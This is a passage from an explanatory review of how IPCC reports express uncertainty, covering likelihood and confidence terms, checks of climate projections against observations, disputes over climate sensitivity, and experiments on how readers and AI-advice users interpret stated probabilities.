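The factor of 1.7 is an upper limit under these assumptions, because "likely" means a probability of at least 66%. If the authors had privately believed that the range had an 80% chance of being right, the factor would have been about 1.3. They could not have expressed that belief with the standard terms. *Implications of expert assessment of climate model (in)adequacy*, a London School of Economics briefing with Erica Thompson as lead author, points out that the scale has no term between "likely" at 66% and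 "very likely" at 90%. Some of the widening may therefore come from the vocabulary rather than from doubts about the models.

Thompson's briefing also splits the remaining probability by cause. It gives a one-in-ten chance that the true value lies outside the range because of uncertainties the models include, and about a one-in-four chance that it lies outside because of something they leave out. The split helps explain the step, but it treats "likely" as exactly 66% rather than at least 66%, so one in four is the most that the wording implies. The briefing's warning that the top of a "likely" range is not a worst case is better supported. The word "likely" doesn't specify the shape of the distribution outside the range, and the warm side may have the longer tail. The IPCC authors described their likely ranges as expert assessments and "not probabilistic", which is hard to reconcile with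 a scale that defines "likely" as a probability.

Other IPCC scientists made the same adjustment in the 2013 report when they estimated the warming that greenhouse gases caused between 1951 and 2010. *Interpreting the Probabilistic Language in IPCC Reports* (Dethier, 2023) describes how they took the narrowest range that contained the 5–95% ranges of two studies, which was 0.5 to 1.3 °C. They called this range "likely" instead of "very likely" to allow for residual uncertainty. Both studies depended on uncertain simulated patterns of warming, and each used a different, imperfect method to account for that uncertainty.

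Lowering a statement by one term on the likelihood scale is simple and transparent, but the scale fixes the size of the step, however much uncertainty is missing. Authors with slight doubts may therefore end up with the same word as authors with serious ones. For global temperature, the 2021 report instead gave less weight to some models.

An AI developer may be able to measure how reliable an AI advisor's ranges are, something IPCC authors had to judge for climate models. The developer could check several hundred of the advisor's past 90% ranges against actual outcomes, and widen new ranges if too many outcomes fell outside. This would work only for questions similar to those already scored. For a policy that no country has tried, the developer would have to rely on judgment, much as the IPCC authors did.

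### What "likely, with high confidence" means

A well-known example of the two scales used together is the 2013 report's assessment of equilibrium climate sensitivity, the warming that eventually follows a doubling of carbon dioxide. The report called it likely to lie between 1.5 and 4.5 °C (high confidence) and very unlikely to exceed 6 °C (medium confidence).

These statements are hard to reason with. "Very unlikely to exceed 6 °C" means the same as "very likely to be below 6 °C", so the latter also has medium confidence, even though it covers all the values in the high-confidence range. And if the sensitivity has at least a 66% chance of lying between 1.5 and 4.5 °C, it has at most about a one-in-three chance of exceeding 6 °C. That conclusion follows from a high-confidence statement, so it should also have high confidence, but the IPCC gave only medium confidence to its own statement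 about values above 6 °C.

Dethier points to an attempt by Helgeson and co-authors (2018) to repair this part of the framework. They propose applying confidence to the probability statement, not to the outcome. The two claims about 6 °C are then consistent. The evidence gives high confidence that the chance of exceeding 6 °C is no more than a third, and medium confidence that it is no more than a tenth. Authors can be more confident in a probability statement if they make it less precise.

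Helgeson and co-authors make this exact by assigning a set of probability distributions to each confidence level. The high-confidence set contains all the distributions in the medium-confidence set, plus some that the evidence makes less plausible. The chance of exceeding 6 °C might range from 0 to 10% across the medium-confidence set and from 0 to 33% across the high-confidence set. Findings are consistent with one another if a single series of nested sets can produce them all. A planner could then choose a set to suit the decision, using the larger one when a mistake would do serious harm and the smaller one when little is at stake and the choice is easy to reverse.

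Others would prefer to simplify the reports, for example by stating only the likelihood where one is available. Helgeson and co-authors object that this would hide progress. The likely range for climate sensitivity was the same in 2013 as in 1990, 1995 and 2001, although the evidence behind it had grown greatly, and only a separate rating of the evidence can show that. Their objection is persuasive, but their proposal would give report authors more work and departs from the usual procedure, in which a team settles its confidence in a finding before it considers a probability. Since the confidence levels remain qualitative, two teams could also still disagree about how much wider a high-confidence statement has to be.

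Dethier raises the more basic problem that the probabilities behind the word "likely" come from different kinds of statistics. The 2021 report drew on three studies of the warming that humans had caused by 2010–2019, with 5–95% ranges of 0.89–1.17, 0.92–1.30 and 0.94–1.22 °C. It combined these into a likely range of 0.8 to 1.3 °C. The first study's range is Bayesian, so it has a 90% probability of containing the true value, given the data and the researchers' starting assumptions. The second study used classical statistics, so its 90% means that if researchers used the method again and again, 90% of their ranges would contain the true value. Because the likely range combines both kinds, it doesn't have exactly either meaning.

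Dethier concludes that a likelihood term expresses, on a scale from 0 to 1, how well the evidence fits a finding according to the best available method. On this reading, IPCC authors can summarise studies that use different statistics, but readers cannot safely put the number into a cost-benefit calculation. Dethier may well be right about how authors choose their terms. However, Mastrandrea and colleagues define the terms as probabilities of events and outcomes, so an engineer who reads "likely" as at least a two-in-three chance is following the published definition.

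### When authors cannot justify a probability

Authors sometimes have important evidence that does not justify assigning a probability. The simplest response is to report only a confidence level, or only that evidence is limited and agreement is low. This is honest, but it doesn't help a coastal planner who has to choose the height of a sea wall.

The 2021 report went further on sea level. *The use of decision making under deep uncertainty in the IPCC* explains that the IPCC based its probabilistic projections on processes in which it had at least medium confidence, then published separate, higher figures that included ice-sheet processes in which it had low confidence. It presented the higher figures through storylines, which describe how an outcome could physically come about without giving its probability. A storyline might follow the collapse of an ice shelf and the faster flow of the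 glaciers behind it. The IPCC calls such possibilities "low-likelihood, high-impact outcomes", a term it also uses for outcomes whose probability is not well known. The report also gave the range of dates by which the sea might reach a particular height, which is often more useful to someone deciding when to build.

Planners can use storylines without first agreeing on probabilities. Specialists in decisions under deep uncertainty start with a proposed policy and look for the conditions in which it would fail, whereas experts usually predict the future and then recommend the policy that best suits the prediction. In one method, robust decision making, analysts run a plan through many simulated futures. An algorithm then finds the few uncertain factors that best separate the futures in which the plan meets its goals from those in which it doesn't. The United States Bureau of Reclamation and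 seven states used this method to look for ways to make water supplies in the Colorado River Basin less vulnerable.

With another method, dynamic adaptive policy pathways, planners schedule decisions ahead of time. Suppose a coastal defence plan stops working once the sea has risen by 30 cm. Planners use different scenarios to estimate the earliest and latest dates this might happen, choose a follow-up measure and allow enough time to build it. They then monitor the sea level and bring the measure forward if necessary. Flood managers in the Netherlands and New Zealand use this method.

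The IPCC's working group on impacts and adaptation stated with high confidence in the sixth assessment that such methods enable timely decisions that avoid foreseeable harm. The examples show that public bodies can use the methods on real problems. They are weaker evidence that the decisions turned out better, since showing that would require a comparison over several decades with similar places that planned from ordinary forecasts. The methods also still require judgement about probability, because a city can't afford to prepare for every storyline and somebody has to decide which ones to take seriously.

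### How authors use the framework

Janzwood examined how authors applied the 2010 guidance in the IPCC's three special reports of 2018 and 2019, which covered 1.5 °C of warming, land, and the oceans and ice. Janzwood counted the uncertainty terms and interviewed 14 people who had written or overseen the two later reports.

Confidence terms made up 79% of the uncertainty terms in the Summary for Policymakers of the 1.5 °C report, 94% in that of the land report and 98.5% in that of the oceans report. Likelihood terms, the only ones that anyone can check against outcomes, were rare. They made up 6.4% of the uncertainty terms in the 1.5 °C summary, and 71% of the likelihood terms in that report's chapters came from a single chapter, which had an unusually large share of physical scientists among its authors. In some places, authors also used "likely" in its everyday sense, without meaning a stated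 probability.

Statements of low certainty were fairly common in the chapters but almost disappeared from the summaries. Authors told Janzwood that space was short and that governments wanted to hear what scientists knew. Leaving most of these statements out makes the summary look more certain than the chapters, even if every sentence is accurate. A policymaker who reads only the summary may not find out which important questions remain open.

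The interviewees disagreed about what the scales meant. Most thought a likelihood term gave the result of a particular study or model, and that authors then had to judge that result separately. One thought "very likely" and "very confident" meant practically the same thing. A team working on glaciers had lowered its rating to medium confidence because its models were simple, but admitted it had not done so consistently. Several people blamed time pressure, and some said teams had left the uncertainty terms until the end of the writing.

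Only two of the 14 interviewees had worked on the IPCC's physical science reports, whose authors use likelihood terms most. The interviews are therefore good evidence of confusion among authors who mainly use confidence terms, but weaker evidence about those who write most of the probability statements. Janzwood recommends practice exercises with examples from authors' own fields and an additional editor to check how chapters use the terms. Each team should also set and publish its own rule for converting evidence and agreement into confidence.

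A recent preprint, *Operationalising the IPCC uncertainty guidance for climate policy evaluation*, proposes replacing some of this judgement with a procedure that others can repeat. It covers quantitative studies of policies already in force, such as measurements of how much a carbon tax has cut emissions. It would base confidence ratings on systematic reviews, in which researchers search for all the relevant studies and assess them by rules fixed beforehand. Where no such review exists, authors would follow a set of intermediate steps.

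This proposal comes closer to the job of an AI policy advisor than the other work on the IPCC framework described here. A developer could ask an AI advisor to follow the same published rules as a human team, then compare the two sets of ratings. Agreement would show that the AI advisor applies the rules as people do, but not that highly rated findings are more often true.

### The Seventh Assessment Report

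The IPCC is working on its Seventh Assessment Report. It opened the first draft of the physical science volume to expert reviewers from 10 August to 2 October 2026, and plans to release the final synthesis by late 2029 (IPCC, 2026).

Governments have not agreed when the three main volumes should appear. At a meeting in Addis Ababa in October 2026, they failed for the sixth time in a row. On 4 December they approved a 2027 budget, which allows work to continue, but postponed the decision on dates until a meeting in Singapore in March (Carbon Brief, *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks*, 2026). Many developed countries, small island states and the least developed countries want all three volumes by 2028, in time for a review of progress under the Paris Agreement (Basu, *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues*, 2026). Saudi Arabia, Russia,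 India, China and Kenya are among those that want more time, partly to protect scientific rigour and allow wider participation. The four timetables that governments were considering in October all put the physical science volume in April or May 2028 and differ mainly over the other two (Bomzan, *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*, 2026).

The guidance on uncertainty appears unchanged since 2010. The Sixth Assessment Report kept it, partly so that readers could compare its findings with those of the Fifth. There is no sign of a replacement for the Seventh.

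## Comparison with observations: how climate ranges have held up

The IPCC's 2013 report forecast, with medium confidence, that the average global temperature for 2016–2035 would "likely" be 0.3 to 0.7 °C above the 1986–2005 average. A decade later, the Climate Lab Book blog post *Comparing climate predictions with subsequent observations* checked the forecast against five temperature records. The years 2016 to 2022 fell in the middle or the warmer half of the range, and 2023, which had not yet ended, was heading for the upper end. The post describes the forecast as reasonable but a little cautious, since the lower limit could have been 0.4 °C. Around 2013, scientists were finding that gaps in coverage had made some temperature records understate past warming, but part of that research appeared too late for the IPCC to use.

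The next year, 2024, was hotter still. *Emergent constraints on climate sensitivity and recent record-breaking warm years* (Boardman, Clarke and colleagues, 2026) identifies it as the first year more than 1.5 °C above pre-industrial temperatures. The 2013 report put the forecast's baseline period, 1986–2005, at 0.61 °C above pre-industrial, so 2024 was almost 0.9 °C above the baseline. Revised records make the baseline period warmer and the difference slightly smaller. But the forecast is for a 20-year average, and a strong El Niño coincided with the heat of 2023 and 2024.

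The 20-year average won't be known until 2036, but a rough calculation suggests that it will end up near the top of the range. The midpoint of 2016–2035 is six and a half years after the midpoint of 2016–2022, and at 0.2 °C per decade, the planet warms by 0.13 °C in that time. If the first seven years averaged 0.5 °C above the baseline, the whole period would average about 0.63 °C, which is inside the range. If they averaged 0.6 °C, it would average about 0.73 °C, just above the range.

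Older projections can be checked against a longer record. Hausfather and co-authors (2020) compared 17 past projections of global temperature, the earliest from 1970, with the warming that followed. After allowing for wrong guesses about emissions, 14 of the 17 effectively matched observations, according to *New climate models predict greater warming than previously thought* (2020), an article by the campaign group Extinction Rebellion. Judged on temperature alone, ten matched. The allowance is fair if the aim is to test the physics, because a modeller in 1975 could not know how much coal people would burn. Someone who had used the projections to plan a harbour would care more about the lower figure.

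### Why so few outcomes cannot establish calibration

Fourteen matches out of 17 is 82%, but even if the tests had been independent, the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere from 57% to 96% (a 95% confidence interval). They were far from independent, since researchers compared all the projections with the same planet over overlapping decades. By the same formula used for the effective number of models, if the correlation between any two results is 0.5, 17 tests are equivalent to 17/(1 + 16 × 0.5), or about two, independent tests. The match rate also doesn't measure coverage, which requires a range stated in advance with a probability attached.

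The outcome of a single "likely" range is weak evidence about calibration. Suppose a reader gives even odds that the IPCC's "likely" ranges contain the true value 66% of the time or only 40% of the time. If the 2016–2035 range turns out to be right, the reader's probability for 66% should rise from 50% to 0.66/(0.66 + 0.40), or 62%. If the range turns out to be wrong, it should fall to 36%.

Scientists would need about 90 independent outcomes to measure how often outcomes fall within such ranges, to within ten percentage points. Collecting them from forecasts of global temperature for successive 20-year periods would take 1,800 years. Ranges for sea level, ice and rainfall add outcomes, but many of those ranges would fail together if the planet warmed more than expected.

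Some physical relationships are easier to check over shorter periods. *Climate models with moderate climate sensitivity best simulate the magnitude* (Bimpiri, Hocking and Mauritsen, 2026) examines whether the Earth's energy imbalance in 2001–2012 predicted how much warmer 2013–2024 would be. The imbalance is the difference between the energy the planet absorbs from the sun and the energy it sends back to space. In the simulations, a larger imbalance tended to come before more warming, and a straight line fitted to all the runs matched the observed warming. Individual runs were much less accurate. Among runs with about the observed imbalance, one cooled and another warmed more than twice as much as the Earth did. This was only one test of the fitted line, and the researchers already knew the outcome when they drew it.

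### The hot models

For many years, scientists usually weighted every CMIP model equally, a practice known as "model democracy". According to *How climate scientists should handle 'hot models'* (2022), a Carbon Brief article by scientists, this gave reasonable ranges largely because the models' sensitivities agreed with other evidence. That agreement broke down in CMIP6. In 18% of the new models, doubling carbon dioxide eventually warmed the planet by more than 5 °C, and 27% were more sensitive than any CMIP5 model. About a fifth fell outside the IPCC's very likely range of 2 to 5 °C, nearly all of them above it.

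Other evidence pointed the opposite way. Several studies found that the most sensitive models reproduced past temperatures poorly, and those tested on the last ice age simulated it poorly too. In a 2020 review, Sherwood and colleagues combined temperature records, evidence from the distant past and studies of physical processes, and concluded that the range should be narrower. The IPCC agreed, and in its 2021 report for the Sixth Assessment it gave a likely range of 2.5 to 4 °C for equilibrium climate sensitivity, half as wide as the 1.5 to 4.5 °C it gave in 2013.

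The IPCC therefore had new models that did not match its own assessment of how sensitive the climate is. In 2013 it had kept the models' range and described it with a weaker likelihood term, but that would not have helped this time because the centre of the range was too high. The IPCC moved the range instead. It averaged the results of three studies that had weighted the models by how well they matched past temperatures. It then combined this average with results from an emulator, a simple climate model with adjustable sensitivity, set to the newly assessed value.

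The result was an assessed range of global warming for each scenario. Its central estimate for 2100 was 0.2 to 0.7 °C lower than the plain average of the CMIP6 models, depending on the scenario. That is 15–29% less warming relative to 2015–2020. The assessed ranges were similar to those from the previous generation of models, although many CMIP6 models were more detailed and more realistic in other ways.

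The IPCC provided assessed projections only for global temperature and sea level. Researchers who wanted to know about heatwaves in Spain still had to use the models directly, and many kept averaging all of them. The Carbon Brief article suggests keeping only models whose transient climate response (TCR) lies between 1.4 and 2.2 °C, the IPCC's likely range. Doing so discards about 40% of the models and reproduces the assessed global warming closely. It also discards useful information, because some models that warm too fast may still simulate rainfall well. The large uncertainty about future drought in the south-west of North America, for example, has little to do with how sensitive a model is.

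To study a world that is 2 °C warmer without discarding any models, researchers can take each model's climate at the point where it has warmed by that much, whichever year that is. A hot model gets there early, but its simulation of a 2 °C world may be as good as any other model's. Planners still need a separate estimate of when the world will reach 2 °C.

Neither method covers the worst cases. A filter that admits only models within the likely range excludes outcomes that together have up to a one-in-three chance, according to the IPCC. The scientists who proposed the filter recommend using the hot models separately to study these risks, because a sensitivity above 5 °C remains possible.

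### The dispute over TCR

The assessed range for the transient climate response (TCR) depends partly on how well models match observed warming, and scientists now disagree about what that warming implies for TCR. The IPCC's best estimate in 2021 was 1.8 °C, with a very likely range of 1.2 to 2.4 °C.

The main studies on both sides use a method called an emergent constraint. Models that have warmed faster in recent decades usually have a higher TCR, so researchers plot one against the other and fit a straight line:

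TCR = sΔT + η

Here ΔT is a model's past warming, s is the slope of the line and η is a constant. The researchers then put the measured warming into the equation to calculate the TCR. The result is uncertain because the models are scattered around the line and natural fluctuations have affected the measured warming.

Boardman and colleagues applied this to 31 CMIP6 models, using the warming between 1975–1985 and 2014–2024. They found a TCR of 1.81 °C, with a 90% range of 1.28 to 2.33 °C. Including the record heat of 2020 to 2024 raised the central estimate by less than 0.05 °C. Corrections to old measurements had a larger effect. Earlier studies that used the same method gave figures about 0.1 °C lower, mainly because they relied on older versions of the temperature records.

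Gyuleva, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Recent Temperature and Energy Imbalance Trends Point to Higher Estimates*, argue that natural variability had made the planet look less sensitive than it is. They trained a statistical model to estimate natural fluctuations from maps of surface temperature. For training they used climate simulations, where they could find the fluctuations in each run by subtracting the average of all the runs of the same climate model. When they gave the statistical model maps of the real world, it estimated that natural variability had reduced the warming trend of 1981–2014 by 0.026 °C per decade. One of the earlier studies had used exactly that period, and correcting for the fluctuation raises its estimate of TCR by 0.21 °C.

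By 2024 much of this effect had disappeared. For 1981–2024, the correction raises the estimate only from 1.7 to 1.8 °C, the same figure that Boardman and colleagues found. Gyuleva and colleagues reach a higher range than Boardman and colleagues because they also use 2001–2024, which gives 2.0 °C, and add satellite measurements of the energy imbalance.

The satellite evidence builds on a 2025 paper in *Science* by Gunnar Myhre and co-authors. In models that warm strongly, the planet absorbs more sunlight as ice melts and clouds change, but it also sends more heat to space because it is hotter. These changes largely cancel, so the total imbalance is a weaker guide to a model's sensitivity than the split between sunlight and heat. Myhre and co-authors found that models with low sensitivity could not reproduce the observed trend in absorbed sunlight. In *Constraints on low climate sensitivity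 models*, Myhre describes further refinement of such satellite tests as a promising way to reduce the uncertainty. Gyuleva and colleagues used the split to estimate TCR and got 2.4 °C.

| Estimate of TCR | Evidence | Central value (°C) | 90% range (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC, 2021 | Several kinds | 1.8 | 1.2–2.4 |
| Boardman and colleagues | Temperature, 1975–2024 | 1.81 | 1.28–2.33 |
| Gyuleva and colleagues | Temperature, 1981–2024, uncorrected | 1.7 | 1.2–2.2 |
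| Gyuleva and colleagues | Energy imbalance, 2001–2024, uncorrected | 2.4 | 1.8–3.0 |
| Gyuleva and colleagues | Temperature and energy imbalance together | 2.25 | 1.9–2.6 |

The last row is the weakest part of the argument. It shows where the range Gyuleva and colleagues got from temperature overlaps with the one they got from the energy imbalance. They call this overlap an informed guess. The lower limit comes from the satellite data and the upper limit from the temperatures of 2001–2024. Had they used the longer temperature record, the upper limit would have been 2.3 °C.

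Overlap is a poor measure of uncertainty because it shrinks as the estimates move apart. In the table, the two uncorrected ranges overlap only between 1.8 and 2.2 °C. If the satellite-based estimate of TCR had been even higher, the overlap would have been narrower, and scientists would have seemed more certain even though the evidence conflicted more. Combining the two uncorrected estimates as independent and normally distributed gives about 2.0 °C, with a 90% range of 1.6 to 2.4 °C. Even this wider range is probably too narrow, since both estimates rely on the same climate models and may share their errors.

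Before the correction, none of the models reproduced both the observed temperature and energy trends. After it, one family of models did when both trends were taken from 2001–2024. Gyuleva and colleagues conclude that the models may share a fault, that the climate may have begun to respond differently, or both. They also cannot rule out natural variability as the reason recent temperatures give a higher figure than the longer record. In a conference summary, they describe estimates from shorter, more recent trends as much more uncertain.

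*The world is on track to warm 25% more* (Aris, 2026), a news article, draws a much stronger conclusion than the study it covers. Aris reports that the study has appeared in *Earth's Future* and that the discarded models "were right". The study says only that they are becoming harder to exclude. Aris also raises the warming expected by 2100 under current policies by 25%, from 2.6 to 3.25 °C. But the 2.6 °C includes warming that has already happened, which a higher TCR cannot change. If 1.4 °C has already happened, adding 25% to the remaining 1.2 °C gives a total of about 2.9 °C.

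Other scientists Aris quotes were more cautious. Drew Shindell of Duke University welcomed the correction for natural variability but was not yet convinced that the radiation trends are a good way to judge models. Steven Sherwood, who led the 2020 review, called the conclusion plausible and expected the recent heat to push up estimates whatever method researchers used. So far, the increase of less than 0.05 °C that Boardman and colleagues found only slightly supports that expectation.

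Myhre and co-authors found that the record imbalance satellites observed in 2023 was larger than in any CMIP6 model, but they used one run of each model. Bimpiri and colleagues used 239 runs of 30 models, and 2023 fell within the range. But only 10 of the 30 models agreed with the observed trend for 2001–2025, and 13 agreed with the average size of the imbalance. The simulated imbalance was typically too large at the beginning of the period and too small at the end. Bimpiri and colleagues think this points more to natural variability or incorrect inputs, such as the amount of pollution, than to models that are not sensitive enough.

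The average size of the imbalance fitted best in models with an equilibrium climate sensitivity of 3 to 5 °C. Bimpiri and colleagues call this moderate, but its upper part lies above the IPCC's likely range. Equilibrium sensitivity is also a different quantity from TCR. The simple two-layer ocean model that they use allows a rough conversion:

TCR ≈ F/(F/ECS + εκ)

F is the extra heat trapped when carbon dioxide doubles, about 3.9 watts per square metre, and ECS is the equilibrium climate sensitivity. The product εκ describes how strongly the deep ocean holds back surface warming. Bimpiri and colleagues set it at 1.3 × 0.7, or 0.91. An ECS of 3 °C then corresponds to a TCR of about 1.8 °C, and an ECS of 5 °C to about 2.3 °C. On this conversion, their result covers most of the range where the estimates of Boardman and Gyuleva overlap, so it cannot be used to choose between them. The three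 studies differ less than their titles suggest. All three make a TCR well below the IPCC's best estimate look less likely than it did a few years ago, although the temperature-based range still extends down to 1.3 °C.

### How a short record can mislead

A small error in the observed trend has a large effect on the estimate of TCR. In Gyuleva and colleagues' figures, correcting the trend by 0.026 °C per decade changed the estimate by 0.21 °C, or about 0.08 °C for each hundredth of a degree per decade. A natural fluctuation that lasts for most of the record can therefore lead scientists to favour the wrong models.

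Suppose that greenhouse gases warm one model by 0.20 °C per decade and another by 0.25 °C, and that the second model is right. Natural variability cools the real planet by 0.03 °C per decade, so thermometers show 0.22 °C. A common way to weight models is

weight = exp(−d²/2σ²)

where d is the difference between the model and the observation, and σ is the error that the researchers allow for. If they allow only for measurement error and set σ at 0.01 °C, the correct model gets 8% of the total weight. The combined projection is then narrow and centred on the wrong model. If they also allow for natural variability and set σ at 0.03 °C, the correct model gets 43%. The projection is less precise, but it still includes the right answer as a serious possibility.

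Climate scientists know this and allow for variability. Boardman and colleagues tested what would happen if they had underestimated it by a factor of 2.7, the most extreme case among their models. Their range grew only slightly, to 1.18–2.42 °C. But this test treats cooling and warming fluctuations as equally likely, so it widens the range without moving its centre. Gyuleva and colleagues claim to know which way the fluctuation went, and correcting for it moves the centre. That correction improves the estimate only if a statistical model trained on simulations also works on the real climate.

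More years of data reduce the effect of natural variability, but they don't correct faults in the models. Bimpiri and colleagues report that the model KACE-1-0-G came very close to the observed trend in the energy imbalance, although its trend was weak both before and after 2015. The match probably came from a jump in that year, when the simulation switched from historical inputs to a future scenario. In CESM2, a drop at the same point hid a strong upward trend. Weighting models by their match with the satellites would therefore favour KACE-1-0-G and penalise CESM2 for reasons unrelated to how they will respond to carbon dioxide.

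Modellers also adjust most models, directly or indirectly, to reproduce past temperatures and the total energy imbalance. Gyuleva and colleagues note that an observation loses its value for choosing between models once modellers have tuned the models to it. Developers of AI advisors face a similar problem when training data contain the answers to test questions. They could also repeat the mistake of relying on a short record if they weighted advisors by their scores on a few dozen recent forecasts. If most of those forecasts concerned one election, a surprise result could favour the advisors that happened to lean towards the winner.

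## Experiments with readers: how people interpret stated uncertainty

Even a well-calibrated forecast can mislead people who misread its wording. The IPCC defines "very likely" as a probability of at least 90%, but most readers in an international study took it to mean about 70%, according to a press release from Fordham University. Suppose the events a forecaster calls "very likely" happen 90% of the time. A reader who takes the phrase to mean 90% has an expected Brier score of 0.09. A reader who takes it to mean 70% has a worse expected score of (0.7 − 0.9)² + 0.09, or 0.13, and expects 30% of the events not to happen, instead of 10%.

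### Words with and without numbers

In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) showed 223 people from the University of Illinois community 13 sentences based on the IPCC's 2007 report. For each sentence, participants moved a slider to the probability they thought its authors had in mind, then gave the lowest and highest values the authors might have meant. One group saw only the sentences, and another could open the IPCC's table defining its probability terms at any time. Two more groups saw a numerical range beside each term, either the IPCC's or a narrower one.

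The international study used eight sentences. One group saw the words and could consult the table, while the other saw the numbers next to the words. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes almost 11,000 responses from 25 samples in 17 languages.

| Term | IPCC definition | Illinois: median estimate, without and with numbers | International: estimates inside the IPCC range, without and with numbers |
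|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | at least 90% | 86%, 90% | 19%, 37% |
| Likely | at least 66% | 67%, 70% | 38%, 48% |
| Unlikely | at most 33% | 33%, 24% | 37%, 43% |
| Very unlikely | at most 10% | 33%, 17% | 16%, 32% |

In every international sample, people's estimates were closer to 50% than intended. Some of this would happen even without bias, because a reader who misjudges "at least 90%" has much more room to go too low than too high. But that doesn't easily explain a typical estimate of 70%.

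The Illinois participants disagreed widely, although their medians look better. A quarter of them put "very likely" below 70%. When the phrases appeared without numbers, the median was the same for "unlikely" and "very unlikely", partly because of double negatives in the test sentences. The researchers had reversed the wording of four sentences to get enough low-probability examples, so one claimed, for instance, that it was "unlikely" that there had "not" been significant warming. A reanalysis by Smithson with Budescu, Broomell and Por found that negative wording made people's judgements worse.

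The table of definitions helped only slightly. In Illinois, 6% of the ranges people gave lay entirely within the IPCC's range without the table, and 14% with it. Numbers beside the words helped more, reducing the share of best estimates outside the IPCC's range from 53% to 41%. People also noticed how precise the numbers were. When the researchers printed a narrower range for "very likely", the range readers gave shrank from 23 percentage points to 11.

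FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language* reports that, across all four terms, the share of correct readings in the international study rose from 27% to 40% when the answer was printed in the sentence. Three in five estimates were still wrong. One of the researchers told reporters that people let their own opinions influence their reading. In Illinois, however, attitudes to climate change were not consistently linked to how people read the terms.

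Language also affects how people interpret stated uncertainty. *Lost in translation?* compared British and Chinese readers and found that the Chinese readers' interpretations were further from the IPCC's definitions and varied more. Budescu reports that printing the numbers made interpretations more similar across languages, which would be useful for an AI advisor that answers in dozens of languages.

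### Definitions that follow everyday use

Another remedy is to change the definitions. In *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015) took about 340 Americans' estimates of what each term means on its own and worked out which term best fitted each probability. This gave 75–100% for "very likely", 40–75% for "likely", 15–40% for "unlikely" and 0–15% for "very unlikely". Half of British readers' estimates for the IPCC sentences and 45% of Australian readers' estimates fell inside these new ranges, compared with 27% and 25% for the IPCC's ranges.

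Part of this improvement is automatic, since the new range for "very likely" is two and a half times as wide and so includes more answers. But under the new definitions, an author could also call an event with a 40% chance "likely", even though it probably won't happen. Budescu recommends printing a range every time and narrowing it when the evidence allows, which avoids much of this problem.

Official bodies also define the same words differently. Ho and colleagues list "very likely" as 80–95% at the US National Intelligence Council and 75–85% at the UK's Defence Intelligence. The UK range doesn't overlap with the IPCC's. If an AI advisor uses the phrase without a number, its users have to guess which meaning applies.

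The IPCC has not adopted these proposals. Future Earth's *Medium confusion* predicted in 2014 that the existing conventions would probably survive because the IPCC had worked hard to develop them. Verma, Howgego and Padma, reporting for SciDev.Net, found two IPCC authors who disagreed. Shreekant Gupta thought the IPCC should consider the international study carefully, but N. H. Ravindranath saw no need for change because policymakers from 195 countries had raised no serious objection to the current terms. The lack of objections is weak evidence that the policymakers understood the terms. People tend to assume that others read such phrases as they do, so someone who has misread one has no reason to object.

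### What the terms mean to IPCC authors

The scientists who write the reports don't all interpret the terms the same way either. In *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports*, Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2022) surveyed 346 experts who were contributing to the sixth assessment, though many skipped questions.

The researchers asked experts what range of probabilities "likely" conveys when it comes with high confidence, and half of the answers fell within the IPCC's definition. With medium confidence, only 18% did. For "very unlikely", 42% of the answers fell within the definition with high confidence and 20% with medium confidence. Medium confidence moved both ends of the experts' ranges towards 50%. In Illinois, 16% of the readers with access to the table gave answers within the definition of "likely", though the sentences they read had no confidence rating.

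Many readers seem to lower a stated probability when the confidence attached to it is low, although the official guidance keeps the two separate. This is reasonable, since weaker evidence usually justifies a wider range, but the writers may have already allowed for the weaker evidence. In 2013 the IPCC replaced "very likely" with "likely" because of doubts about its models, so a reader who discounts "likely" again for the same reason counts those doubts twice.

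Among physical scientists, 87% said they knew the guidance well and 81% said they followed it always or very frequently, compared with 64% and 53% of social scientists. Only 16 physical scientists answered these questions, so the size of the gap is uncertain. When asked to assign a confidence level based on descriptions of evidence and agreement, the experts gave slightly more weight to evidence. When evidence was robust but agreement was low, 14% declined to give a level, compared with 3% when both were at their highest. One respondent complained that the confidence terms are hard to apply to human choices and values, which are a large part of what a policy advisor has to assess.

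### Wrong advice without a hedge

The climate experiments test what people think a statement means. Experiments with AI usually test whether people accept an answer.

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, July 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*, and could always decline to answer. Some had access to answers from a language model, Step 3.5 Flash. The researchers chose details that the model almost always got wrong, because following good advice is sensible and excessive reliance is easier to detect when the advice is wrong.

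| Experiment | How the advice appeared | "I don't know" without AI | "I don't know" with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | On request, live | 36% | 6% |
| 1b | On request, prepared | 44% | 3% |
| 2 | On request, prepared | 17% | 1% |
| 3 | On request, prepared | 32% | 2% |
| 4 | Automatically | 35% | 1% |

Among participants with no money at stake, the share of correct answers fell from 27.5% without AI to 9.2% with it. People with AI answered more questions but got fewer right, so the advice must have replaced some answers that would have been correct.

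The second experiment also measured confidence on a scale from 0 to 100. Average confidence was 29.6 without AI and 75.9 with it. People working alone got 28% of the answers right, so their average confidence roughly matched their accuracy. People using AI got 10% right. The group without AI answered "I don't know" more often, but that explains little of its lower confidence. Even if all of those answers had come with zero confidence, the group's other answers would have averaged only about 36.

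Small payments made people more careful. In the third experiment, some participants gained 10 cents for a correct answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one. Among those with AI, the payments raised "I don't know" answers from 2% to 8% and correct answers from 11% to 16%. People also asked for advice less often.

The experiments measure the effect of unhedged advice that is nearly always wrong. No group saw the AI express doubt, so nobody knows whether a hedge would have brought back the "I don't know" answers. The effect might also differ if the advice were usually right. Newer models, including GPT-5.5, all failed one of the six questions but often got the others right.

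### AI answers with a number or a hedge

In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions, each with an AI answer. Half the AI answers were wrong. One group saw only the answers. The other groups also saw the model's uncertainty, shown as a single score for the whole answer, as a score for each step of the reasoning, or as highlighting on individual words.

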